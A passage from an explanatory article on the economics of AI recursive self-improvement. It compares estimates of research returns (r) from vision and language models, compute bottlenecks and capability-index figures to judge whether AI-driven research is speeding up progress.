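| Whole training process, lower estimate | 3.5x | 1.1 |
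| Whole training process, higher estimate | 10x | 2.1 |

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, which use papers as the input, are higher, between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if AI systems did all the research, r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress. The central estimate based on the inputs in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* is exactly at the threshold, before allowing for the share of research effort that a fixed stock of chips would hold back.

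That allowance is probably larger for language models than it was for vision. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, and Epoch AI estimates that 90% of the research compute OpenAI used in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If computing makes up two thirds of research effort and the elasticity of substitution is 1, r would have to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. Language-model researchers often can't test an idea at the scale that matters, as ImageNet researchers could with a single affordable run on the actual benchmark.

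Besiroglu and colleagues give reasons to expect findings from computer vision to apply to other fields. The fields share most of their techniques, including the Transformer, and larger networks reduce errors in a similar way on text, images and other data. They also note that vision had plenty of labelled images, and that extra compute may help less where data are scarce.

The makeup of research input is also changing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If this use made up 5% of research spending, an invented figure, and everything else tripled each year, research effort would grow about 4.5-fold a year while that growth lasted. Efficiency would have to grow as fast to keep r at 1. If it still grew threefold a year, r would be 0.73. No one outside the companies knows the real share.

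The vision estimate can still show how much r affects whether progress is speeding up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to estimate how much each extra point must add to research effort for progress to speed up without more chips or people. If r is 1, each point must add about 15%. The paper roughly estimates that each point has actually added 9% since early 2025, based on a fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported and that the paper describes as very likely too high. The vision estimate of 1.45 would lower the required figure to about 11%, still above 9%. Hernandez and Brown's doubling time, which gives an r of 0.82, would raise it to 19%. The tenfold efficiency gain in language models, which gives an r of 2.1, would lower it to 7%, and by that measure progress would already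 be speeding up.
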